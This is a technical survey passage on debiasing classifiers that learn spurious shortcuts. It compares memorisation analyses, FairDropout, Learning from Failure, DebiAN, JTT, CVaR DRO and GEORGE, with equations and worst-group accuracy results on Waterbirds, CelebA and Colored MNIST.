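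LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally improve worst-group accuracy, but only when the classes are suitably balanced. Repeating samples from the smaller class, or weighting them more heavily, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments at first, but the gain collapsed during long training. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA, whose images are used repeatedly in training. Removing samples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it also removed many of the 184 landbirds on water.

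Theoretical results are mixed too. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) finds that, in regression, larger models generally improve minority-group performance or leave it stable. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), the harm from size depends on the ratio of features to samples and on the share of core features. So size alone doesn't determine whether a network memorises its exceptions instead of learning from them.

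### Signs of memorisation in trained networks

Bayat and colleagues measure memorisation by how much a model's prediction on a sample depends on having trained on it. They estimate this "self-influence" as the probability that the model gives the correct label after training with the sample, minus the probability after training without it. On Waterbirds, exceptions had higher self-influence than aligned images under ordinary training. The difference shrank under their remedy, memorisation-aware training, which uses held-out predictions. But rarity alone could raise the score, because removing one of 56 waterbirds on land takes away a larger share of what the network can learn about that group than removing one of 3,498 landbirds on land. Fazla and Hashemi similarly warn that when a difficulty score rises with a sample's loss, it mostly reflects the spurious feature, so it is a poor measure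 of how hard the bird itself is to recognise.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tested for memorisation by blurring the training images after a ResNet-50 had finished training on Waterbirds. The blur changed the network's predictions for about 70% of the exceptions in each minority group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar interprets this as a sign that the network had fitted the exceptions through fragile, image-specific details. The result comes from one dataset and one training run, and it has another possible explanation. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but preserves the colours and coarse shapes of the background, so it would also change the prediction of a network that correctly recognised an exception by its beak or plumage.

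The same network correctly classified 77.8% of new landbirds on water and 57.3% of new waterbirds on land. It had learned something about birds that carried over to new images, so the theorem's extreme outcome, in which the classifier gets every new exception wrong, doesn't describe this network.

### The neuron study

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that memorise. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and compared its accuracy on training and test images.

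| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.36 |
| Landbird on water | 47.83% | 35.68% | 12.15 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.64% | 56.98% | 12.66 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.63% | 96.26% | 1.37 |

The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger for the exceptions, as expected if the network memorises some of them. But in training, this network correctly classified only 88 of the 184 landbirds on water and 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land. At its test accuracy, it would have got about 66 and 32 right, so memorisation accounts for roughly 29 of the 240 exceptions. The network got 113 wrong even in training, so its failure on new exceptions owes more to the shortcut than to memorisation.

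You et al. kept the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, not the one that best fitted the training set, which may explain why memorisation was only partial. The network they kept is therefore a poor test of the case in the theorem, where the classifier fits every exception.

They then searched for neurons that mattered especially to the exceptions. (In a ResNet, they counted each channel, a filter applied across the whole image, as one neuron.) For each group, they found the neurons whose weights had the largest effect on that group's loss, as measured by the gradient, and set the top one, two or three to zero. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points on the majority groups, but on the minority groups it changed by up to 11.96 points, equivalent to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water.

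You et al. conclude that a few neurons memorise the exceptions. The drop alone doesn't establish this, because a network that classifies an image correctly by a small margin may misclassify it after almost any disturbance. Comparing training and test accuracy is more informative, because removing a neuron that stores details of particular training images should lower accuracy on those images but not on new ones. When You et al. zeroed three of the neurons with the largest weights, accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.72 points in training and only 0.31 in test. That supports memorisation, although 10.72 points is just six images. For landbirds on water, the changes were 1.63 points in training and 2.17 in test, which doesn't fit memorisation.

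They also tried to counteract these neurons. After ordinary training, they repeatedly copied the network without the 0.01% of neurons with the largest weights, and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. However, the procedure also added a new loss function and more training, and the gain depended heavily on the settings. With 10 rounds of this training instead of 20, worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, below the original 64.0%. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the removal of memorisation alone.

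### Removing the memorising neurons

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, come closer to a direct test. They took a ResNet-50 trained normally on CelebA and selected 100 images of blond men and 100 from the other groups. For each image, they removed neurons one by one until the network's prediction changed, choosing neurons that mattered to that image but little to others. The images of blond men needed fewer removals. When they then removed the neurons found for one blond man at a time, worst-group accuracy on test images improved in about 75% of cases. If those neurons had helped the network classify blond men in general, removing them should have lowered that accuracy.

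FairDropout builds this separation into training. It divides the neurons of one layer into general neurons, which every sample uses, and memorising neurons. Each training sample uses its own fixed random subset of the memorising neurons. With the settings from the CelebA experiment, a layer of 1,000 neurons would have 200 general and 800 memorising ones, and each image would use all 200 general neurons and about 160 of the memorising ones. The network can then store details peculiar to one image in that image's memorising neurons, while patterns common to many images have to go through the general ones. At test time, the method switches off all the memorising neurons.

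With the memorising neurons left on, worst-group accuracy on CelebA levelled off at about 45%, as in ordinary training, but with them off it was about 80%. Both figures come from the same trained weights, so the switched-off neurons must account for the difference. This is stronger evidence than a gap between training and test accuracy, because it shows that the network could recognise many more blond men without those neurons.

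This still doesn't prove that those neurons held only memorised details. Switching off most of a layer can also shift the balance between the two answers, and a network that predicts "blond" more often will classify more blond men correctly without having learned anything new about hair. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they have assumed, not shown, that the general neurons memorise less. Their results suggest that this assumption can fail. When they raised the share of general neurons from 20% to 50%, with each image using 10% of the memorising neurons, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 71.7% to 56.1%. The larger set of general neurons may have had more room to memorise exceptions.

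The gain is also smaller against a better-tuned baseline. In a benchmark where researchers chose all settings without group labels, ordinary training reached 69.1% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA, and FairDropout, which limits memorisation, reached 75.6%. The figures were 57.6% and 77.8% on Waterbirds, and 66.4% and 70.3% on MultiNLI. FairDropout also beat ordinary training by 3.8 points on a set of cat and dog photographs and by 2.0 points on a set of chest X-rays. Even with FairDropout, worst-group accuracy remained well below 100% on all five datasets.

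## Training a biased and a debiased network side by side

FairDropout limits memorisation without identifying exceptions, whereas Learning from Failure (LfF) identifies them by training two networks at once. Nam and colleagues introduced LfF in 2020. One network is a bias amplifier and the other is the target model, which the paper calls the biased and debiased models. Researchers still use this design. *EMO-Debias* (2025) adapts it to speech emotion recognition, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) compares a newer method with it.

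### A loss that favours easy samples

If a network gives the correct label a probability *p*, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is −ln *p*. LfF trains its amplifier with a different loss, generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As *q* approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At *q* = 1 it is simply 1 − *p*. The chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ:

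$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = -p^{\,q-1}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta} = p^{\,q}\left(-\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right) = p^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

GCE therefore multiplies each sample's ordinary gradient by *p*^*q*. This barely changes the gradient for samples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, but removes almost all of it for samples that the network gets badly wrong. Once the amplifier starts to pick up the colours in Colored MNIST, *p* rises for the aligned images and falls for the exceptions. Training then gives more weight to the aligned images, which strengthens the amplifier's reliance on colour.

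Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) introduced the GCE loss in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* to stop mislabelled images from misleading a classifier. A network that has learned the common patterns assigns a low probability to a wrong label, so GCE gives that example little weight. For the same reason, when a network has learned a shortcut, GCE gives little weight to correctly labelled images that don't fit it. Zhang and Sabuncu also found that training is very slow at *q* = 1. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy at this setting never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes through the data, while ordinary cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. Nam and colleagues took their setting, *q* = 0.7, from this paper.

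### The relative difficulty score

The target model trains on ordinary cross-entropy, but with a weight for each sample. Nam and colleagues call this weight the relative difficulty score:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x) + \mathrm{CE}_D(x)}.$$

CE_B is the amplifier's cross-entropy loss on the sample, and CE_D is the target model's. The score is close to 1 if the amplifier's loss is much higher than the target model's, and close to 0 if it is much lower. The algorithm runs as follows.

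1. Initialise the two networks separately.
2. Draw a batch of training samples (256 in the experiments).
3. Update the amplifier with the GCE loss.
4. Compute both networks' cross-entropy on each sample in the batch, and from these the score.
5. Update the target model with its own cross-entropy, multiplied by the score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until training ends, then keep the target model and discard the amplifier.

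The amplifier's training doesn't depend on the target model at all, while the target model's training depends on both networks.

The table compares one aligned image and one exception from Colored MNIST after the amplifier has learned the colours. As in the earlier example, the amplifier gives 99% probability to the digit that usually has the image's colour and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. We assume that the target model gives the correct digit 70% on both images. The gradients are with respect to the amplifier's raw output for the correct digit.

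| Quantity | Aligned image | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier's probability for the correct digit, *p* | 0.99 | 0.0011 |
| Size of the ordinary gradient, 1 − *p* | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| GCE's multiplier, *p*^0.7 | 0.993 | 0.0086 |
| Size of the GCE gradient | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Amplifier's cross-entropy, CE_B | 0.010 | 6.80 |
| Target model's cross-entropy, CE_D | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Relative difficulty score | 0.027 | 0.950 |

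If there are 99 aligned images for every exception, and the amplifier is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the one exception would contribute about as much to the gradient (0.999) as all the aligned images together (0.99), so the amplifier would soon start to learn the exceptions. With GCE, the exception contributes less than a single aligned image.

The target model's weighting shifts toward the exception, which gets 0.950 / (0.950 + 99 × 0.027), or about 26%, of the total weight, compared with 1% in ordinary training. This shift takes a little while to develop because two untrained networks have similar losses, so every sample starts with a score near 0.5.

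### Results

Nam and colleagues varied the share of aligned samples in the training data and measured accuracy on unbiased test images.

| Aligned share | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 45.24% | 59.95% |
| 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 30.21% | 49.43% |
| 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 22.72% | 41.37% |
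| 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 17.93% | 31.66% |

On Colored MNIST, LfF's gain over ordinary training grew from 8 points to 28 as examples that contradict the bias became rarer. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain was largest when 98% of training examples followed the bias and smaller at 99.5%. LfF also beat Group DRO in all eight settings.

LfF's gains come with lower accuracy on aligned images. With 99.5% aligned training data, it classified 63.49% of the conflicting test digits correctly. Its unbiased accuracy was 63.39%, which implies only about 62% on aligned digits, where ordinary training gets practically all of them right. A conference reviewer of the paper by Nam and colleagues noticed the same pattern on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and asked whether the trade-off was unavoidable. Some loss is natural, since colour predicts the right answer on aligned images and the model has stopped using it. But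 a network that recognised digits well would do well on both kinds of image, so the 62% also shows that this one had learned the shapes poorly.

LfF helped less in later tests. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias*, generated a new dataset for every run and included milder biases. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 43.70% to 60.42%. With 5% exceptions it lowered accuracy from 85.48% to 81.18%, and with 20%, from 94.92% to 70.18%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF still helped slightly at 10% exceptions and lowered accuracy only at 20%. We therefore can't assume that LfF won't lower accuracy on a dataset if we don't know how many exceptions it contains.

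Results on photographs also depend on the protocol. On CelebA, Nam and colleagues report that LfF raised unbiased accuracy for hair colour from 70.25% to 84.24%, measured on the validation images at the end of training. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, used the test images and kept the version of each model with the best overall validation accuracy. LfF then raised the average over the four groups only from 79.8% to 80.9%, and worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 43.3%. Choosing by overall accuracy may favour a version that still uses the shortcut, so this protocol could understate LfF's benefit. However, it is closer to what someone without bias labels could do.

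### What the amplification contributes

Nam and colleagues tested whether the amplifier needs GCE by training it with ordinary cross-entropy and leaving the rest of LfF unchanged. The table shows unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST and both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 when 99% of the training data is aligned.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF with an ordinary amplifier | LfF with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
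| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |

Without GCE, the gain disappears on Colored MNIST and shrinks to about two points on the other datasets. Nam and colleagues explain that an ordinary network also learns part of the real task, whereas the GCE amplifier's accuracy on conflicting digits was close to chance.

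The score compares the two networks' losses, which suggests a further reason to train them differently. If both trained with cross-entropy, they would learn much the same things at much the same time. Their losses on any given sample would then be similar, so every score would stay near 0.5. The samples would get nearly equal weights, which amounts to ordinary training.

The weighting also affects accuracy. Nam and colleagues kept the GCE amplifier but replaced the score with a rule from RUBi, an earlier method for answering questions about images. The rule uses the biased model's prediction to mask the target model's. Unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST was then 52.41%, barely higher than with ordinary training.

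### Where joint training goes wrong

The score depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so losses of 0.002 and 0.001 give the same score, 0.67, as losses of 2 and 1. Late in training, when both networks fit nearly every sample, tiny differences in loss can therefore determine the weights. The amplifier may also have fitted the exceptions by then, as Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) observed in *Echoes*. If it has, the score no longer separates the exceptions from aligned images.

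A different problem can arise earlier. In ordinary training, a sample's gradient grows as the network gets worse at it, but LfF can reverse this for aligned samples. If the target model's loss on the aligned image from the example above rises from 0.357 to 2 while the amplifier's loss stays at 0.010, the score falls from 0.027 to 0.005. The gradient with respect to the target model's output, which is the score times one minus the model's probability for the correct digit, falls from 0.0082 to 0.0043. The target model then gets about half as much correction on an image it now misclassifies, which may be one reason for the low accuracy on aligned images.

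The weights can also fluctuate because both losses change at every step. Nam and colleagues therefore compute the score from a running average of each sample's losses, "for stable training". Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that LfF also divides the losses by the largest loss in the same class, and argue that these measures distort the weights. They propose a simpler weight, (1 − *p*_B)^*q*, where *p*_B is the amplifier's probability for the correct label. With *q* = 0.7, the two images in the example would get weights of 0.04 and 1.00. This weight doesn't depend on the target model's loss, so the feedback just described can't occur.

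They compared the two weights within their own method, which adds image reconstruction. The simpler weight gave higher average accuracy in 11 of 12 settings and less variation between runs in 11 of 12. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, its accuracy was 71.63% with a standard deviation of 2.49 points, against 64.17% and 5.74 points for the relative difficulty score. But their complete method did worse than the original LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10 when exceptions made up 2% or less of the data, so the change of weight isn't a clear improvement overall.

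As *Agree to Disagree* (2022) points out, LfF can't work at all if every training sample is aligned.

### Trading one shortcut for another

Real data may contain several shortcuts. Li and colleagues built Multi-Color MNIST, a dataset in which each digit has an associated colour for the left half of the background and one for the right half. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. They compared ordinary training, LfF and their own method, DebiAN (Debiasing Alternate Networks), on test images where both colours, one or neither matched.

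| Colours that match the digit | Ordinary training | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Left only | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
| Right only | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Neither | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |

A model trained the ordinary way relied mainly on the left colour. LfF's target model relied almost entirely on the right colour instead. LfF's amplifier had learned only the left colour, the stronger shortcut, so the score gave more weight to images whose left colour did not match the digit. In most of those images the right colour still matched, and it was easier to learn than the digit. When both colours matched in 95% of the training images, LfF's results varied between random seeds, with standard deviations of up to 34 points.

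Another reviewer of Nam and colleagues asked why LfF needs two networks when one network's own confidence could supply the weights. Results on the same dataset partly answer this. Li and colleagues tried the one-network approach with focal loss, which gives more weight to samples that the network itself finds hard. When only the right colour matched, its accuracy was 3.3%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary training.

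### DebiAN: a discoverer and a classifier in turn

LfF's amplifier learns whatever is easy in the data, regardless of what the target model has learned. DebiAN instead trains an auxiliary network, the discoverer, to find weaknesses in the current target model, which Li and colleagues call the classifier. The discoverer divides images of one class into two groups so that the gap in the classifier's performance between them is as large as possible. Such a gap violates equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to recognise members of a class equally often in both groups. The discoverer isn't strictly a bias amplifier, because it doesn't predict the class.

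Let *g*ᵢ be the discoverer's probability that image *i* belongs to group 1, and let $\bar P_1$ and $\bar P_0$ be the classifier's average probability for the correct class in the two groups, weighted by *g*ᵢ and 1 − *g*ᵢ. For *n* images of one class, the discoverer minimises

$$-\log\left|\bar P_1 - \bar P_0\right| \;-\; \log\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2g_i - 1)\right|\right).$$

The first term rewards a large gap. The second penalises groups of unequal size, because the discoverer could otherwise create a large but meaningless gap by putting every image in one group and leaving the other group's average at zero.

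The classifier then trains on cross-entropy, with each image weighted by 1 plus the probability that it belongs to the group with the lower average. Li and colleagues alternate the two updates, training the classifier on one batch with the discoverer fixed, then the discoverer on another batch with the classifier fixed. If the classifier drops one shortcut and takes up another, the discoverer can find the new one.

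The penalty for unequal groups has an awkward consequence, since exceptions are rare and the correct division is very unequal. Suppose that *k* of the *n* images are exceptions and that the classifier's probability for the correct class is lower on them by δ. If the discoverer puts all the exceptions and some aligned images into a group of *m* images, at most half the total, the gap is δ*k*/*m* and the bracket in the second term is 2*m*/*n*. The total loss is

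$$-\log\frac{\delta k}{m} - \log\frac{2m}{n} = -\log\frac{2\delta k}{n},$$

which doesn't depend on *m*. A group that contains only the exceptions is therefore no better, by this measure, than one filled up with aligned images until it holds half the class. This assumes all-or-nothing assignments and equal confidence within each kind of image, so real training may favour one division over another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can make the correct division harder to find, but without it DebiAN's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 52.9% to 38.5%.

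DebiAN also upweights exceptions much less than LfF does. An exception can count at most twice as much as an aligned image, so with 99 aligned images for every exception, even a perfect discoverer raises the exceptions' share of the total weight only from 1% to 2%. This fits the results on Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned data, where DebiAN kept 100% accuracy on aligned digits but reached only 24.83% on conflicting ones. LfF scored 54.13% on aligned digits and 57.11% on conflicting ones, though Li and colleagues ran its published code and could not reproduce its published figures.

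Which method looks better depends on how one averages these numbers. Li and colleagues weight aligned and conflicting accuracy equally, which gives DebiAN 62.41% and LfF 55.62%. Nam and colleagues' measure of unbiased accuracy gives aligned digits a weight of one tenth, so LfF would score about 57% and DebiAN about 32%.

In Li and colleagues' tests on photographs, DebiAN did better than LfF, with 69.88% against 62.98% on BAR and 52.9% against 43.3% on the worst group of CelebA. They also trained models to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and classrooms in one collection of photographs, without specifying a bias beforehand, and tested them on another. Ordinary training reached 79.3% accuracy. LfF lowered this to 71.1%, while DebiAN stayed about the same at 80.0%. Hu and colleagues later compared the methods on BFFHQ with 0.5% exceptions and found smaller differences, with worst-group accuracy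 of 35.6% for ordinary training, 33.2% for LfF and 40.0% for DebiAN.

Alternating the training contributes little to these gains. When Li and colleagues trained the discoverer once and then froze it, using a classifier trained on one pass through the data, average accuracy over the four kinds of Multi-Color MNIST image fell only from 72.0% to 70.7%. However, accuracy on images where neither colour matched fell from 16.0% to 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

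## Using a first model's mistakes to find the exceptions

Learning from Failure and DebiAN update both of their networks throughout training. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, trains its two models one after the other. Samples that the first model misclassifies get extra weight, and the weights stay fixed while the second model trains.

1. Train a first model by ordinary ERM for *T* epochs, meaning passes through the training data.
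2. Collect the error set *E*, which contains every training sample that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each sample from *E* appears λ times and every other sample once.
4. Train a second model on the new set, again by ordinary ERM, and discard the first.

The second model therefore minimises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on sample *i*, and the weight *wᵢ* is λ for samples in *E* and 1 for all others. With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. JTT uses no special loss to strengthen the shortcut and relies on stopping the first model early. A model that fits every training sample would leave *E* empty, so the results are sensitive to *T*.

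The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the settings that Liu and colleagues chose for each dataset.

| Dataset | *T* | λ | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

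JTT closes 48% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. It has lower average accuracy than ordinary training on all four datasets, by 1.5 points on CivilComments and 7.6 on CelebA. Its gains depend heavily on the group labels in the validation data.

### What the error set contains

On Waterbirds, the error set includes 87.5% of the worst group, or 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But only 19.1% of the images in the set belong to that group. To see what the rest are, one can use a figure that Liu and colleagues call enrichment, which is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Together with the group sizes, the enrichment figures imply an error set of about 264 images. (Dividing 49 by 19.1% gives 257, probably because the published percentage uses a rounded group size.)

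| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the group | Copies after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 88% | 4,907 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | about 71 | 39% | about 7,200 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | about 140 | 13% | about 14,900 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | about 4 | 0.1% | about 3,900 |

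About 120 of the 264 images (45%) are exceptions of either kind, so the set misses about half of the 240 exceptions. The largest group in the set is waterbirds on water, which the background-only rule classifies correctly.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how many exceptions such a set should contain. Let ρ be the share of aligned samples, and suppose that the first model's answer matches the spurious attribute with probability 1 − ε in every group. It then misclassifies a fraction ε of the aligned samples and 1 − ε of the exceptions, so the exceptions' share of the error set is

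$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. At ε = 0.05, only half of the set would be exceptions, because aligned samples are so common that even a low error rate on them adds many to the set.

JTT's first model doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its error rate also depends on the class. It misclassifies 13% of waterbirds and almost no landbirds when the background matches the bird, and 88% of waterbirds and 39% of landbirds when it doesn't. In both cases the error rate is higher for waterbirds, which make up only 23% of the training images. The error set therefore reflects the model's tendency to predict the more common class as well as its reliance on the background.

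### Why a set with so many aligned images helps

The extra copies of waterbirds on water help make the background a weaker predictor of the bird type. In the original training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. After upweighting, these shares are about 67% and 56%. The background-only rule would be right on only 61% of the new training set, less than the 64% a model could get by always answering "waterbird".

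Upweighting only the true exceptions works less well than JTT. When Liu and colleagues used group labels to do this, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.9%, almost 11 points lower. One problem is that a single upweighting factor can't balance both the backgrounds and the classes. Repeating every exception nineteen times would balance the backgrounds, but landbirds would still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by sampling all four groups equally often, and reached 88.0%.

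Liu and colleagues also changed the contents of the error set. When they removed all the waterbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. At λ = 100, this removal would leave about 7,200 landbirds on water against 1,057 waterbirds, so water would now be associated with landbirds. When they instead swapped every image in the error set for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86%.

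The swap suggests that the error set helps mainly by changing how much each group counts, and that the specific images the first model found difficult matter little. The test is weak for waterbirds on land, though, because the set already contains 49 of the 56, so a swap can hardly change the selection. In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced the aligned images in the set with random aligned images, and worst-group accuracy dropped significantly. Since 77% of all aligned images are landbirds on land, this replacement would have removed most of the extra waterbirds.

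Class imbalance matters even more on CivilComments. Enrichment is about 8.5 for every group of toxic comments and below 0.1 for every group of non-toxic comments. The error set makes up 11.3% of the training data (recall divided by enrichment, or 96.9% / 8.58). *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) puts the toxic share of the training comments at the same 11.3%. The first model's mistakes are therefore almost the same as the toxic class, and repeating them six times raises that class to about 43% of the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels alone does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

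Idrissi and colleagues tested class balancing on all four datasets. They sampled the classes equally often, without identifying exceptions, and compared the result with their own runs of ordinary training and JTT.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
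| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Average | 73.5% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, which for JTT on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. More strikingly, ordinary training did much better than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, with 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.2%, which left JTT little to improve. The comparison may be slightly unfair to JTT, because each method got 50 random combinations of settings and JTT has six settings to tune, while the other two have four. But class balancing takes about half as long per epoch, so it is a sensible baseline for any method that upweights mistakes.

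JTT has less to gain where the classes are already the same size, as in Corrupted CIFAR-10. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) lists its accuracy there as only 1 to 2 points above ordinary training, while Learning from Failure gains 7 to 11 points. A poorly chosen *T* could also explain the small gain.

### Keeping the error set fixed

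Liu and colleagues tested whether the second model's current mistakes might be even more useful than the first model's. On Waterbirds, they replaced the error set every *K* epochs with the second model's own errors and retuned the other settings for each *K*.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |
| never | 86.7% |

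Updating the error set frequently lowered performance by 10 to 15 points, but updating it every 50 epochs did no harm. This is probably because the second model soon fits the exceptions, and they then drop out of the error set. At λ = 100, their weight falls to a hundredth of what it was, and the model can start relying on the shortcut again before the next update adds them back.

An older method, CVaR DRO, chooses its samples anew at every step. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance of the average loss in the worst cases. For *n* training samples and a chosen fraction α, the method minimises

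$$J_{\mathrm{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha) = \max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i} q_i = 1,\;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The maximum puts equal weight on the α*n* samples with the highest loss and none on the rest, so the objective is the average loss of the worst fraction α. No group that makes up at least that fraction of the data can have a higher average loss. If α is small enough, this would guarantee a low training loss for every group without needing group labels.

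CVaR DRO improved worst-group accuracy only slightly on three of the four datasets. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments, at most 3.3 points above ordinary training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose 17 points to 64.4%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%.

The best setting on Waterbirds was α = 0.2, or 959 images. Both groups of exceptions are smaller than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The selection also varied widely during training and at times included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, about 11 images. On CelebA, α matched the size of the smallest group, the 1,387 blond men, but only about 13% of them were among the 1,387 images with the highest losses. JTT's much larger error set contained 95% of them. A larger α can include the exceptions even when some aligned samples are also difficult, but it spreads the weight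 over many samples that don't need it.

### Clustering the first model's features

A model's internal features contain more information than its errors, which show only which side of the decision boundary a sample falls on. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that uses these features to look for groups within each class. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, records the activations of the layer before the output, and reduces them to fewer dimensions. It then clusters each class separately, choosing the number of clusters automatically. Finally, it trains a new model with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

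GEORGE relies on the hidden groups forming separate clusters in the first model's features. Sohoni and colleagues argue that this should hold at least partly in the cases that matter, where the model is much more accurate on one group than another. If two groups had identical feature distributions, the model would be equally accurate on both, so a large accuracy gap means that their features differ. A clustering algorithm may still fail to find the division. Sohoni and colleagues also prove that GEORGE learns as efficiently as if it had the true group labels, but the proof requires that each group follow its own Gaussian distribution and that the method can recover the underlying features.

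The clusters were far from pure. On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster with at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but those birds could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. At those percentages, it would contain 51 waterbirds on land and about 217 on water. The corresponding cluster for landbirds on water contained 93% of those birds, and they made up 33% of it.

Such clusters can still steer training away from the shortcut. The background-only rule misclassifies 5% of the whole training set, but 33% of a cluster in which a third of the images are exceptions. Under group DRO, a rule based on the bird that misclassifies 10% of every group would therefore score better. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2% without using group labels, even for validation. For that result, Sohoni and colleagues reweighted the validation images to match the skewed training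 set. Worst-group accuracy reached 83.3% when they used the balanced validation set without reweighting and chose the version of the model with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster.

On CelebA, GEORGE reached only 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training and 89.3% for Group DRO with true groups. Using features from BiT, a large pretrained image model, raised GEORGE's result to 87.3%, because clustering them produced a cluster that was 93% blond men. But BiT's features did worse than the ordinary model's on the other datasets, and Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic way to choose between the two sets of features.

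Clustering can also find groups that nobody had labelled. In 70% of runs on photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE found a cluster of benign lesions that were harder to diagnose. At least 77% of them had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Training on the clusters didn't improve accuracy on these harder cases, but the clusters showed where the model was weakest.

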